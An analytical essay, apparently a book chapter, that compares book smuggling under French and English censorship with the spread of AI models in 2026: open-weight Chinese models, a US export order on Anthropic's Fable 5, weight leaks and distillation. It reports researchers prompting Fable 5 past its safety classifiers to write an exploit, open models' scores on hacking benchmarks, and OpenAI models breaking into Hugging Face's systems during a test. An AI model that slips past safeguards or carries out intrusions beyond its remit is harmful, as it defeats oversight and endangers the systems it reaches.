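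Money was a strong argument for leniency. Darnton reports that royal officials complained about the capital that foreign printers drew out of the kingdom. In 1763 Diderot wrote a memorandum, *Lettre sur le commerce de la librairie*, for Malesherbes's successor, Antoine de Sartine. He argued that dangerous books would get into France even if soldiers lined its whole frontier. A ban raised a book's price and made people curious, he said, and within four months the book was as common as a licensed one. He wanted the administration to give tacit permission freely so that French workers could print such books.

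Diderot was hardly neutral. According to a note attached to the letter, he must have written it on the booksellers' advice, using material from Le Breton. His "four months" was a figure of speech, and the client in Loudun who wanted d'Holbach's books might have disagreed with it.

Banned books may also have brought in only modest sums. If foreign presses had printed all 3 million of Burrows's libertine books and sold them for 30 sous each, the price used earlier for a banned book of 20 sheets, they would have taken in 4.5 million livres over twenty years. That is 225,000 livres a year, or the wages of 280 to 450 STN typesetters and pressmen. Pirated editions were several times as numerous, but French provincial printers produced many of them.

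The reforms of 1777 dealt with that larger problem by giving provincial printers a cheap way to legally reprint what they had been pirating. Burrows thinks the reforms also helped close France to foreign pirates. Many French printers still ignored the new license, presumably to avoid the fee. Only about one in three surviving editions of the 660 titles it covered had one.

### Puritan and Catholic books in England

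No English importer left an archive like the STN's. Bibliographers have instead counted editions of Catholic books, and they list more than 900 in English printed abroad or secretly at home between 1558 and 1640. Assuming 1,000 copies of each, that would be about 900,000 books. Nobody knows how many of them the authorities seized or how many never left the Continent.

In 1624 the clergyman John Gee published a list of well over a hundred Catholic titles on sale in London, with the names of people who sold them. Gee wanted to alarm his readers, but the list suggests that a Londoner with the right contacts could find plenty of Catholic reading. He also complained that the sellers charged far more than the books were worth, which would have kept poorer Catholics from buying them.

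Some Catholic writing reached many more people through licensed Protestant editions than through the Catholic originals. In 1582 the Jesuit Robert Persons published a guide to Christian life at Rouen. Edmund Bunny, a Church of England clergyman, removed the Catholic passages and published the rest legally in 1584. His version went through far more editions than the original. Richard Baxter, later a leading Puritan minister, read it as a boy in a torn copy that a day-laborer had lent his father. In 1589 William Fulke printed the entire Catholic New Testament beside the official English version to refute the Catholic one, so anyone who bought his book could legally read the forbidden translation.

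Bibles were the most widely read Dutch imports. Joseph Athias advertised that he had printed more than a million for England and Scotland, which together had about six million people. He probably printed far fewer. Most of these Bibles contained a text that the English church approved, so, like pirated editions in France, they mainly hurt a monopoly. The exceptions were Bibles with the Geneva notes, which Laud's party disliked.

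Puritan pamphlets had fewer readers, but some had a political purpose. Between 1638 and 1640 the Scottish Covenanters, who were resisting Charles I's changes to their church, had pamphlets printed in the Netherlands as well as in Scotland, and sympathizers passed them around in England. When Parliament met in November 1640, many members shared the Covenanters' complaints about the bishops, though they had other sources for those complaints, including their own experience of Archbishop Laud.

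### Copies, readers, rules and politics

Offshore presses got many copies through, though most were pirated editions. Burrows's estimate for banned texts still implies about 150,000 copies a year in France, so censorship made such books scarce and expensive in many places but did not eliminate them. Dutch-printed Bibles reached England in large numbers, but the number of Catholic and Puritan books that did so is unknown.

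Readers of banned books are harder to count, and in France they were probably a minority even among people who owned books. Over nearly twenty years the STN sent 1,661 libertine books to Charles-Antoine Charmet and his widow, who ran one of the largest bookshops in Besançon, a town of 32,000. Inspectors visiting the town's booksellers found 18,730 pirated copies of a single prayer book, *L'Ange conducteur*. The Charmets had other suppliers, and customers lent books to friends, so this comparison understates the audience for banned books. But that audience would have to be many times larger to match the one for prayer books. Burrows thinks booksellers talked up their forbidden stock because it attracted a few rich customers.

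Competition from abroad was part of the reason the French state introduced tacit permission and the amnesty of 1777, but the crown never gave up deciding what people could print.

England went further and ended licensing in 1695, but banned books had less to do with it. The House of Commons refused to renew the Licensing Act for mostly practical reasons. The Act let the Stationers' Company extort money from publishers, confined book imports to the port of London, and left valuable shipments at the customs house until they grew moldy. The Commons said little about freedom of opinion. Still, the controls on foreign books helped end licensing because they also burdened lawful importers.

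The claim about politics is the weakest. The New York Review of Books quotes Darnton as conceding that what went on in readers' heads "remains a mystery". The STN had mostly stopped selling dangerous books to France a decade before the Revolution, though people could still have been reading them. In July 1788 the crown invited opinions on how to call the Estates-General, the national assembly that had last met in 1614. Writers responded with thousands of pamphlets, most of which French presses could now print openly.

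The libels on Marie-Antoinette fit the theory worst, because the crown kept out these books, which it feared most, and still lost power. Vergennes had worked hard to suppress them, and Burrows found none in the STN's accounts before the Revolution. Customs officers in Paris first recorded seizing one on July 7, 1789, a week before the Bastille fell.

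## Foreign open-weight models and the US export order of June 2026

A French reader with money and a good bookseller could buy a book that a censor had refused. Nobody abroad can supply Claude Fable 5 itself, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. A foreign developer can only publish a different model that does some of the same work, so a restriction on an American model fails only to the extent that people accept the substitute. In June 2026 the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, and during that time a Chinese company published a strong coding model that anyone could download.

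### Who publishes open-weight models, and why

After people download a foreign open-weight model, neither their own government nor the developer's can switch it off, unlike a chatbot that runs on servers abroad. A government can stop or delay a domestic developer's release, but once people have copies, it has no more control over them than over copies of a foreign model.

American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies now lead, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, DeepSeek makes V4, Alibaba makes the Qwen models that Airbnb uses, and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange.

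Testers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding a closed model that scored about as well and counting the time between the two releases. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matches GLM-5.2, Zhipu's model of June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the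 result of the research group Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's model of August 2026.

| Model | Tester | Kind of test | Months behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
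| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

An open-weight model can be four months behind on one test and seven on another, and GLM-5.2 did worse on tasks with many steps. UK AISI measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up.

Developers' own estimates are more favorable. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, and its download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives a score of 81 on a public coding test against 85 for Opus 4.8. CAISI also used a private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The private result is probably the better guide, because no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

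Zhipu gives away a model that was expensive to make, so it needs another source of income. It sells subscriptions to a coding service for about a tenth of what Anthropic charges for its premium plans. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, sees the free release as part of a wider effort by Chinese companies to win customers who are leaving American models because of rising prices.

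Investors probably matter to Zhipu as much as subscribers do. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million. By July 17, 2026, its market value was $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. At that valuation, the attention a free model attracts may be worth more to Zhipu than anything it could charge for the model.

Publishing the weights also reaches customers who would never send their data to Beijing. The programmer Simon Willison found nine companies selling access to GLM-5.2 through one American marketplace the day after the weights came out (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Zhipu's license lets these companies sell access without paying it, so it gives up that income, but many of their customers would not have bought from Zhipu directly.

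The companies hold some things back. Zhipu gave subscribers GLM-5.2 three days before it released the weights, and it kept a related model that can read images closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed. Chinese developers will presumably publish weights as long as it helps them sell something else, just as the STN printed for France as long as French customers paid. If investors lost interest, the release of new models could soon stop, though the old ones would remain available.

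### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations that look for software flaws to fix them.

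At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as a license requirement, since Anthropic could apply for permission to supply foreigners. The directive did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

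Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

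The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

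If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic's account is not impartial, and it covers only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. Officials may have worried more about what a better bypass could extract, because Anthropic itself considered the model underlying Fable 5 too dangerous to sell without safeguards.

The government began easing the controls on June 26, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

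The June order was meant to keep an American product from foreigners, whereas a French censor restricted what French people could read. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from its foreign customers. A company in Seoul that turned to a Chinese model was therefore replacing a supplier that the US government had shut off, not evading its own government, which had not restricted anything. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the order was the first in which a government made a developer restrict a particular model by nationality (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

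### When Zhipu published GLM-5.2

Sources disagree about when GLM-5.2 was released because Zhipu scheduled subscriber access before the release of the weights. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts the release one day after the order, and Chang was already describing the model as open source on June 15. According to TMTPost's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*, Zhipu announced on June 13 that subscribers would get the model at 5:21 that evening and that the weights would follow the next week. Willison and CAISI both date the weights to June 16. Zhipu's post on the download site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated June 17, perhaps because of the time difference with Beijing.

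The time in the notice was probably a joke, because 5:21 p.m. on June 13 in Beijing was exactly twelve hours after Anthropic received the order. Zhipu could not have trained a model in half a day, so GLM-5.2 was ready or nearly ready when the order arrived, and Zhipu would almost certainly have released it anyway. The order may have hurried the launch, and it certainly helped Zhipu's publicity. The company wrote on social media that "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" and that it believed in a different path. Its shares rose by more than 30 percent the following Monday.

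### Did users switch?

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through a single account. It reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online study of these reports, gives each company's share for the four weeks around the order. The table combines the figures for three other Chinese companies, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi.

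| Share of OpenRouter tokens (percent) | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 37.9 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

The study's data give little support to its conclusion that Zhipu took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after the second week. The conclusion is a natural one, and many commentators also reached it.

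Total traffic on OpenRouter was growing, so Anthropic's share fell faster than its traffic. Anthropic's models handled 5.95 trillion tokens in the week it released Fable 5 and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, a drop of about 0.3 trillion. Even if all of that lost traffic had gone to GLM-5.2, it would account for only about 15 percent of the roughly 2.1 trillion tokens GLM-5.2 handled in that last week. Assuming Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7 percent share of the growing market, it lost about 1 trillion tokens, which is still less than half of what GLM-5.2 gained.

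Daily traffic shows that developers came to Zhipu for its new model, GLM-5.2, and that the order alone sent almost none of them to the older GLM-5.1. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the evening of June 12, and GLM-5.2 did not appear on OpenRouter until June 16. In the three days between, developers could use GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. Its traffic fell to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was only 50 billion on Monday, a working day. On Tuesday, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, traffic to the two models together jumped to 262 billion tokens, and the next day it reached 600 billion.

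Customers who lost Fable 5 could easily go back to Opus 4.8 with the same account and software. About half of the share Anthropic lost was share it had gained from Fable 5's release, since it had 19.1 percent the week before.

GLM-5.2 seems to have drawn much of its traffic from other Chinese models. The five Chinese companies' combined share was 66.8 percent in the first week and 65.8 percent in the last. DeepSeek lost 6.8 points over the month, more than any other company, though no order had restricted it. Google lost 3.2 points, twice as much as Anthropic.

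Chinese models had about two-thirds of this market before Fable 5 existed. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen eight months earlier. A bigger jump came in early 2025, when Chinese models went from 3 to 13 percent of the world market within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1, according to RAND figures cited in *Quantitative Analysis*. No American order could explain that rise. Like GLM-5.2, R1 was good, cheap and new.

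In June, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 from most hosts, and Opus 4.8 cost nearly six times as much, at $25. The gap shrinks when the cheaper model needs more tokens to do the same job. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6 therefore cost about two and a half times as much per task, which is still reason enough to switch even without an export order.

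Zhipu's zeros in the table are wrong because the row seems to count only GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.1 had nearly 2 percent of the market in early June. The study also gets some dates wrong, including July 3 for the return of Fable 5. Its token counts are more reliable than its dates, since the daily figures for GLM-5.2 add up to the weekly ones.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They can change models by editing a line of code, and many want low prices. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud does not appear in the figures. Even if it did, it might take months to change supplier, so a study that ends in June would miss the switch.

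The biggest limitation of the June case is that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The research firm Forrester thought the direct damage to Anthropic was small because companies had not yet built much on the model. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would lead many more of them to look for substitutes, and this case can't show where they would go.

Governments and large companies may have taken the order more seriously than OpenRouter's developers did. Triolo expected them to explore foreign models until Washington explained how it approves American ones. Some considered alternatives to China. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defense, while the founder of the Korean company Upstage called for more self-reliance. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states keep open-weight models as a hedge, because the state that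 produces a closed model can cut off access within days. They add that this hedge is more capable and more exposed to politics than people tend to assume.

### The UK and US tests of Kimi K3

An open-weight model that suits someone who wants cheap code may be a poor substitute for a Mythos-class model at finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that worried the US government. The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, had a chance to measure the difference with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model as a service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. On July 23 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on two main tests.

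The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw and earns credit for every stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

The second is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. The testers give the model a foothold in the network and let it work on its own until it finishes or uses 100 million tokens. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path. Each model gets ten attempts.

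| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, but still far behind its US rivals. It never reached the most dangerous stage of an exploit. It completed one attack, which shows it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without human help once it has a foothold.

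The testers called the assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests, and their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. Scores also vary a little between runs; CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 two weeks earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in, so real companies' networks should be harder to attack.

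The comparison also overstates how useful the American models are to an attacker. To measure the models' full capabilities, the testers switched off the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build around them, which ordinary customers cannot do. Fable 5 refuses even many harmless security tasks, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network. An attacker who cannot get past Fable 5's classifiers may therefore find the weaker Chinese model more useful.

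After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the American models' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Later tests

The security firm Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and reached a similar view. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model could solve one at the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so a few months later. K3 completed none of the harder tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

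Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests, and Zhipu acknowledges there that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. Zhipu also conceded that it would have no control over how people used the model after release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would speed up attacks.

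In October Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could solve 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. The model still trailed the leading ones and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). It did better at ordinary programming, ranking second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA. Companies can therefore get a close substitute from China for coding, but not for Mythos 5's hacking ability. In November Zhipu offered its subscribers GLM-5.4, which can also read images (TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026)).

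An 18-day order ends long before any open-weight model catches up with the model it covers, but a year-long order would probably outlast the lag. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought a sudden jump in hacking ability. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one would match them in October or November. UK AISI declined to predict that, because the four to seven months it measured came from open-weight models catching up with closed models released before the jump.

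## Leaked weights and copied models

Zhipu and Moonshot chose to publish their weights, but other models have spread against their developers' wishes. A developer may publish a model and later regret it, someone with legitimate access may leak the weights, or an outsider may steal them. A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A license binds only the developer, so it prevents some of these much better than others.

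### Releases that the maker regrets

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed them within about a day. They said they had forgotten to test how readily the models produced abusive text, which Microsoft required before release. People had already downloaded the files, and copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face under other accounts. Microsoft had little ground to object because its terms had allowed anyone to redistribute the models.

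A license requirement would probably have prevented this, because a regulator who asked for the test result would have learned that there wasn't one. Using a power to block models after release would have been too late.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each, on February 24, 2023. It sent the files to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On March 3 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole set, about 220 gigabytes. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy for a company to have deleted.

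Meta kept accepting applications and sent takedown notices to sites that offered the files or tools for downloading them, but the torrent kept circulating. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest model on a MacBook. Days later, Stanford researchers published Alpaca, made by training that same model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The data and training cost less than $600.

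In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticizing the company's weak precautions. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. After that, people had little reason to use the leaked models, which were weaker and which businesses could not lawfully build on.

The second leak came on January 28, 2024, when an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2. The leaker had a compressed version with a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy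 came from.

Mensch left the file up and suggested on its page that the uploader consider giving credit. Users converted the compressed weights into a format suited to further training and merged them with other models. Within a month, Mistral launched a stronger closed model.

These leaks did their makers little lasting harm because better models soon replaced the leaked ones. A leaked copy of Claude Mythos 5 would matter far more, since no open-weight model could match its hacking ability for some time.

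A license that covered only public releases would have missed both cases, because Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to a few customers. A stricter license could have required Meta to keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the model there. It could also have required a different watermark in every copy, which might have deterred an employee who feared being caught. No license on the developer would have restrained the person on 4chan, who could share the file without anyone's permission.

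### Evidence of theft

Thieves have taken an AI company's weights at least once. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold an image generator, and the stolen files, including the image model, spread by torrent. Hobbyists based many other models on the leaked one.

No developer has confirmed a leak or theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Several incidents came close enough to cause confusion:

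- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. People copied it widely, but it did not include the weights of any model.
- In April an online group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos. Fortune (2026) quotes a security specialist, Lindner, who concluded that China must have got in too. That was a guess, and using a model through a service does not give anyone the file.
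- In September someone offered Mistral's code for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and as Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, points out, the code looked much like material that had leaked in May.
- In November an anonymous uploader, burner22, in *numbat*, claimed to be publishing an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion weights.

The November claim is unconfirmed, and the uploader's evidence is weak. The uploader noted that the name "numbat" appears in the leaked Claude Code source, but anyone could have read it there. The files also fit together correctly, but a program could produce matching files filled with invented numbers. The best test would be to run the model and see how well it writes, but the uploader says that holding the weights alone would take about 85 of Amazon's specialized AI chips. If the upload is a hoax, it resembles a false imprint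 because it puts a famous maker's name on someone else's work.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, because a government that stole weights would have every reason to keep quiet and the victim might not know. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 American case against a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets allegedly passed to two Chinese companies, so people do try to take valuable files from these firms.

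*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, identifies 38 methods for stealing model weights, in nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. They include attacks through known software flaws that the developer has not patched. A license could require defenses against these methods, but could not guarantee that they would stop a determined intelligence service. A license that applied only at release could also leave a gap, because a thief can still reach a model on the developer's servers while a regulator holds it back.

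A stolen model might never reach the public. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would not profit from selling access to one, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. It would more likely use the model itself, for hacking or to speed up its own research. Such a theft would be a serious security failure, but unlike the LLaMA torrent, it would not give ordinary users a way around national restrictions.

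### How distillation works

A company that distills a model sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems step by step. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They still needed Qwen, which had taken Alibaba far more data and computing power to build.

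*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) is a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question. The practice is legal and common in other countries, and Alpaca was an American example. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

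### The accusation of September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had complained since early 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending its models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood described a memo from the same month in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". The White House repeated the charge in an April memo.

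On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. The table is based on the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | American models it allegedly copied from | Alleged purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training V3 and R1 |
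| Moonshot | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and others | Coding, mathematics and general training |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen's customer service and agent work |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 variants | Coding and agent work in Step 4 |
| Zhipu | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies bought access through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that charged a fraction of the normal price and hid where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another. DeepSeek allegedly also asked models to write out the reasoning behind their answers, which providers usually hide because it can be used to train other models to solve problems. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing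 it.

The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspected distillers and secretly give them subtly worse answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers too and have no way to find out.

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on the development of AI in China. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Chinese officials had been more accommodating when Americans raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitment.

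The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Reuters reports that official Chinese documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distill American models.

### How much distillation contributes

The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

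Nobody outside the companies can settle this, but the dates and quantities narrow the possibilities. Most of the American models on DeepSeek's list came out after the original V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025. Claude 3.7, for example, appeared in February 2025, so it could have influenced only later versions. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many of them.

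Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to improve K3 in the last stage of training, but it must have built most of the model without them.

The agencies also wrote of "billions" of tokens. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in V3's main training run. A small amount of data can still matter a great deal if it is used late in training to teach a valuable skill, as the Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples were meant to do. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million requests it counted to DeepSeek, the company the agencies discussed most. DeepSeek may have obtained more from other providers.

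Distillation therefore probably helped these companies add particular skills quickly and cheaply, especially coding and step-by-step reasoning. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that they needed it to build good models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China went further in their November report, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

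### What a license can do about distillation

A license that controls release can delay distillation, because nobody can copy a model's answers before the developer sells access to it. After that, any customer could copy them. The regulator could require identity checks and limits on use, but the transfer stations exist to get around such checks.

The order of June 12 may have been an attempt to prevent this kind of copying. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic replied that the government had never raised the issue. Hoefer also points out that export law suits file transfers better than a service that answers questions, because with a service it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the answers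 or the ability itself.

### Distilled models and pirated editions

A company that distills a model saves money by using work that someone else paid for, as the STN did when it reprinted Paris books and seldom paid authors. The American agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data that DeepSeek had taken from other models.

The legal position is also similar. A French privilege did not bind a printer in Neuchâtel, and an American company's terms of service are hard to enforce in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Some of those copied from have been accused of copying too. Writers and publishers have sued OpenAI and Anthropic for training models on their books without permission.

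A pirated edition of *Candide* contained the same story as the original, apart from misprints, but a distilled model only approximates the model it copies, and does best at the kinds of task the copyist asked about. Although Moonshot allegedly used Fable 5's answers, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in the British and American hacking tests. Leaked weights are more like a pirated edition, because the copy is exact unless someone compresses it.

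Even an approximate copy may be good enough to matter to a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. The House chairmen cite a September report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. The developer competes with Zhipu, but its finding is consistent with the improvement that other testers measured in GLM-5.3.

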